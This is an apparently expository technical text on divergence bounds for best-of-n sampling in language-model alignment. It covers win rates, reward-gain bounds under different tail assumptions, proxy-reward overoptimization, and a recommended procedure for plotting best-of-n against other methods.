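Beirami and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the vertical axis shows measured values. Many comparisons use the win rate, which is how often the returned response scores higher than a fresh one from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half a win. The formula for the win rate is n/(n+1), because the best of n responses wins unless the fresh one is the best of all n+1. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is also an upper bound, so using it makes best-of-n look better than it is.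 With the checker and n = 16, the formula gives 94%, but the true win rate is 85%. If a plot used formulas for both axes, its best-of-n curve would contain no data and would be the same for every model and reward.

The choice between reward and win rate can also change which method looks best. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that earlier approaches are suboptimal when win rate is the objective.

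### What the bound can and cannot support

K_n can reliably certify that best-of-n stays close to the reference policy. Someone who must keep the divergence below 3 nats can use up to 53 responses per prompt, for any model and any deterministic reward, without measuring anything. Beirami and colleagues suggest that compliance teams could use such a guarantee to show that a deployed policy hasn't drifted far from a safe one. For rare failures, the limit on the probability ratio is more informative than the divergence. If the reference policy writes a dangerous response once in a million times, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million.

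Showing that another method drifts less than best-of-n requires an estimate of D_n or a lower bound on it. An upper bound is not enough, because if a trained policy has a divergence of 2.5 nats and the upper bound K_64 is 3.17, either the policy or best-of-64 could have the larger divergence.

| Claim | Is K_n enough? |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n stays within a given divergence | Yes, if K_n is within it |
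| Best-of-n drifts less than a trained policy | Yes, if the trained policy's measured divergence is above K_n |
| A trained policy drifts less than best-of-n | No |
| Best-of-n earns more reward for its divergence than a trained policy | Yes, if its measured reward is higher and K_n is no larger than the trained policy's divergence |
| A trained policy earns more reward for its divergence than best-of-n | No |
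| Two reward models moved the policy equally far at the same n | No |

### A limit on the gain in reward

An upper bound on the divergence also limits how much reward best-of-n can gain. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves this limit for rewards with sub-Gaussian tails. A reward r is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ² if, for every real number λ,

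log E[ exp(λ·(r − E[r])) ] ≤ λ²σ²/2,

where both averages are over the reference policy. Roughly, extreme rewards are no more common than under a bell curve with variance σ². For a Gaussian reward, σ² is simply the variance. Any reward with a limited range is also sub-Gaussian, with σ equal to half the range.

For any policy π, the gain in average reward over the reference policy is then at most

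√(2σ²·KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

To prove it, take any λ > 0 and compare π with the policy that multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(λ·r). The KL divergence between the two can't be negative. Writing it out gives

λ·gain ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E[ exp(λ·(r − E[r])) ] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ²σ²/2.

Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2·KL)/σ, which makes the right side smallest, gives the bound.

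The bound increases with the divergence, so it still holds when K_n replaces the true divergence. The next table compares the bound with the exact gain of best-of-n for a Gaussian reward with σ = 1.

| n | K_n (nats) | Gain of best-of-n | Bound √(2K_n) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

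At n = 16, best-of-n gains 1.77, about 8% less than the bound of 1.92. A policy that reweights outputs by factors proportional to exp(λ·r) reaches the bound exactly, because multiplying a normal density by such a factor shifts it without changing its shape. Plotted against d, the bound is a straight line with slope √2·σ, which fits the steady early rise that Gao and colleagues observed.

For the coin, the choice of divergence matters much more. The rewards are 0 and 1, so σ is 1/2. At n = 64 the true divergence is 0.69 nats, which limits the gain to 0.59, fairly close to the actual 0.50. With K_64 = 3.17 nats the limit is 1.26, which is useless because the average reward starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1.

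Turned around, the inequality gives the lower bound on the divergence that some comparisons need:

D_n ≥ gain²/(2σ²).

If best-of-16 raises the mean of a Gaussian reward by 1.77 standard deviations, its divergence D_n is at least 1.56 nats. A trained policy with a measured divergence of 1.2 nats has therefore diverged less than best-of-16, as long as the assumption about the tails is correct.

The variance factor σ² should describe the rewards for a single prompt. The spread of rewards over a dataset also includes differences between easy and hard prompts, which can't contribute to the gain from best-of-n. To bound the average gain, one can average σ² and the divergence separately over prompts and insert the two averages into the bound.

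### When the tails are heavier

Most reward models have no built-in maximum score, so treating their rewards as sub-Gaussian is an assumption, and a sample gives little information about the far tail. If rewards above the minimum follow an exponential distribution with mean and variance 1, best-of-16 raises the expected reward by 2.38, more than the 1.92 that the bound would allow with σ = 1.

Mroueh covers such cases with a weaker condition called sub-gamma tails, which adds a scale parameter c. The bound becomes

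√(2σ²·KL) + c·KL.

For the exponential reward, σ and c are both 1, so the bound at n = 16 is 3.75. This bound is valid but much looser.

Even heavier tails can leave no useful bound. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t² under the reference policy. Rewards above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this probability to one in a thousand, and otherwise samples like the reference policy, increases the average reward by at least about 1,000 but has a divergence of only 0.02 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that if the error in a proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies score arbitrarily well on the proxy but earn no more true reward than the reference policy. Best-of-n would need a billion draws to match the policy in the example, because it makes a response at most n times likelier.

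### The refinement by Rényi divergence

The square-root bound uses only the tails of the reward under the reference policy. If one also knows the tails under the optimized policy, Mroueh's refinement can give a lower limit. Let σ_ref² and σ_π² be the variance factors under the two policies, and let D_a be the Rényi divergence of order a, for a between 0 and 1. The gain is then at most

√( 2·[(1−a)·σ_π² + a·σ_ref²]·D_a/a ).

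As a approaches 1, this becomes the original bound. A smaller a puts more weight on σ_π², so the refinement can help when the optimized policy's rewards are tightly concentrated. But dividing by a smaller a also raises the bound, which can outweigh the benefit.

For rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, σ_ref² is 1/12. Best-of-16 raises the mean reward by 0.44, and the original bound on this gain is 0.553. Its rewards are concentrated near 1, so σ_π² can be set to 1/72. With a = 0.3, the refined bound is 0.537, only slightly closer to the true gain.

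For a Gaussian reward, the refinement doesn't lower the original bound. The upper tail of the best-of-n reward distribution decays like that of the original distribution, so σ_π² is no smaller than σ_ref².

The refinement shows that policies can't reach the square-root bound only if the refined limit is strictly lower than that bound. The policy that shifts a Gaussian reward reaches the original bound exactly. Mroueh presents the refinement as a sign that policies can't reach the bound in general, and connects this to Goodhart's law. But Goodhart's law is about the difference between a proxy and the true goal, and the refinement involves a single reward.

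### When the reward is only a proxy

Let r be the proxy that best-of-n maximizes and r* the true reward, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. Best-of-n can change the average of the error r − r* by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that selection moves. The true gain is therefore within 2ε·n^(−1/(n−1))·(1 − 1/n) of the proxy gain. At n = 16, this margin is 1.56ε. For a Gaussian proxy with standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.2, best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by 1.77 and the true reward by between 1.45 and 2.08. Mroueh bounds the true gain from above by adding the same error term to the square-root bound.

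A uniform bound ε on the proxy's error can't explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Under such a bound, the loss never exceeds 2ε, while a Gaussian proxy reward keeps rising with n. A lasting fall requires larger errors among the responses that the proxy scores highest.

For reinforcement learning, Mroueh assumes that the proxy overestimates the true reward by at least δ times a KL divergence. The limit on the true gain is then

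√(2σ²·KL) − δ·KL′,

where KL is the divergence of the policy optimized for the proxy, and KL′ that of the policy optimized for the true reward. If the two are equal, the limit is d·(√2·σ − δ·d), the same form as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n. Mroueh says that this explains the dip in true reward. It is closer to a restatement, since the assumption already contains a loss proportional to the divergence, and Gao and colleagues fitted a different form to their reinforcement learning results.

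K_n can't replace the divergence in a subtracted term such as δ·KL′, because an overestimate there would make the result too small, and it might no longer be an upper bound on the gain.

### How much optimization the training data can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how the best achievable reward depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their model, each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with variance σ², and a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. For a policy with divergence at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

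σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit with K is the square-root bound again. The limit with M exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no gain on average. An average of at most 2pM covered responses are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many Gaussian rewards is at most about σ·√(2·log(2pM)) above the mean.

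The researchers tested the predicted growth with M using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and sampled 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold reward over all n closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992. A fit to log M was nearly as good (0.990), and a fit to √M was much worse (0.803). These results don't depend on the choice of horizontal axis, because the highest reward is the same whether the points are plotted against n, K_n or the true divergence.

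The choice of axis does matter for the theory's advice to set the divergence budget at roughly log(pM). If M is 300,000 and p is 0.001, the limit from the data, log(1 + 2pM), is 6.4 nats, which corresponds to about 1,600 responses per prompt under K_n. If the true divergence is lower than K_n, this n uses less than the budget, so the error is on the side of caution. The choice of p matters more, because p is a stylized quantity that nobody has measured.

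Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with policies that weight the 8,192 responses in proportion to exp(β·r), and calculated their divergence from a uniform choice within the pool. This divergence is log n − H(w) from Phan and colleagues, with n = 8,192. When β is very large, the weighted policy returns the best response in the pool, as best-of-8,192 does. But its divergence within the pool is log 8,192 = 9.01 nats, while K_n is 8.01. Plotting both on the same axis would put them one nat apart, and this time the error would favour best-of-n.

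### A procedure for reporting results

A researcher who plots best-of-n against other methods can avoid most of these problems with data that the experiment already produces.

1. Record n, the sampling temperature, the rule for breaking ties, and whether the scorer gives the same response the same score every time. Measure every method from the same reference policy, at the temperature that supplied the best-of-n draws.
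2. For each prompt, look for repeated responses and tied scores among the n candidates, and save the probability of the returned response.
3. Choose the horizontal value from the table below, calculate it for each prompt, and average over prompts.
4. Measure the reward or win rate on the vertical axis. If the reward is a proxy, also show the true reward, or the best available substitute for it.
5. Plot the estimated divergence and mark K_n as its upper limit. If the two differ by more than about 0.1 nats, connect them with a horizontal bar. Print n beside each point, so that readers can recover the original setting.
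6. Give the standard error of the estimate, and say whether it is an upper bound on average.

| Reward and responses | Horizontal value for best-of-n | What to state |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, repeatable score; long free text | K_n, with the average of d_n as a check for common responses | Upper bound, nearly exact at ordinary n |
| Continuous, repeatable score; short answers | Average of d_n | Upper bound on average; K_n may be far too high even at n = 16 |
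| Pass/fail or a few score levels; random tie-breaking | Estimate from a pool of scored responses much larger than n | Pool size and success rates; K_n only as a limit |
| The same, but with no extra responses | The smaller of K_n and the average of log(n/T) | Upper bound on average |
| Judge that samples its scores independently | K_n, or a pool estimate from the scores | Upper bound, possibly far too high for the responses themselves |
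| Soft best-of-n | The smaller of K_n and the average of log n − H(w) | n, β and the number of pools |

Here d_n is the estimator of Beirami and colleagues, and T is the number of candidates that share the highest score.

Consider a mathematics benchmark with a pass/fail checker and n = 64. The reference policy's success rate is 0.01 on a quarter of the problems, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 on the other three quarters, respectively. Best-of-64 raises the average pass rate from 33% to 87%. Its average divergence is 1.27 nats, so its point should be plotted at 1.27, with a bar extending to K_64 = 3.17. Suppose a trained policy matches best-of-64's pass rate on every problem, with a measured divergence of 2 nats. If best-of-64 were plotted at K_64, the trained policy would appear to use over a third less divergence, when it actually uses over 50% more.
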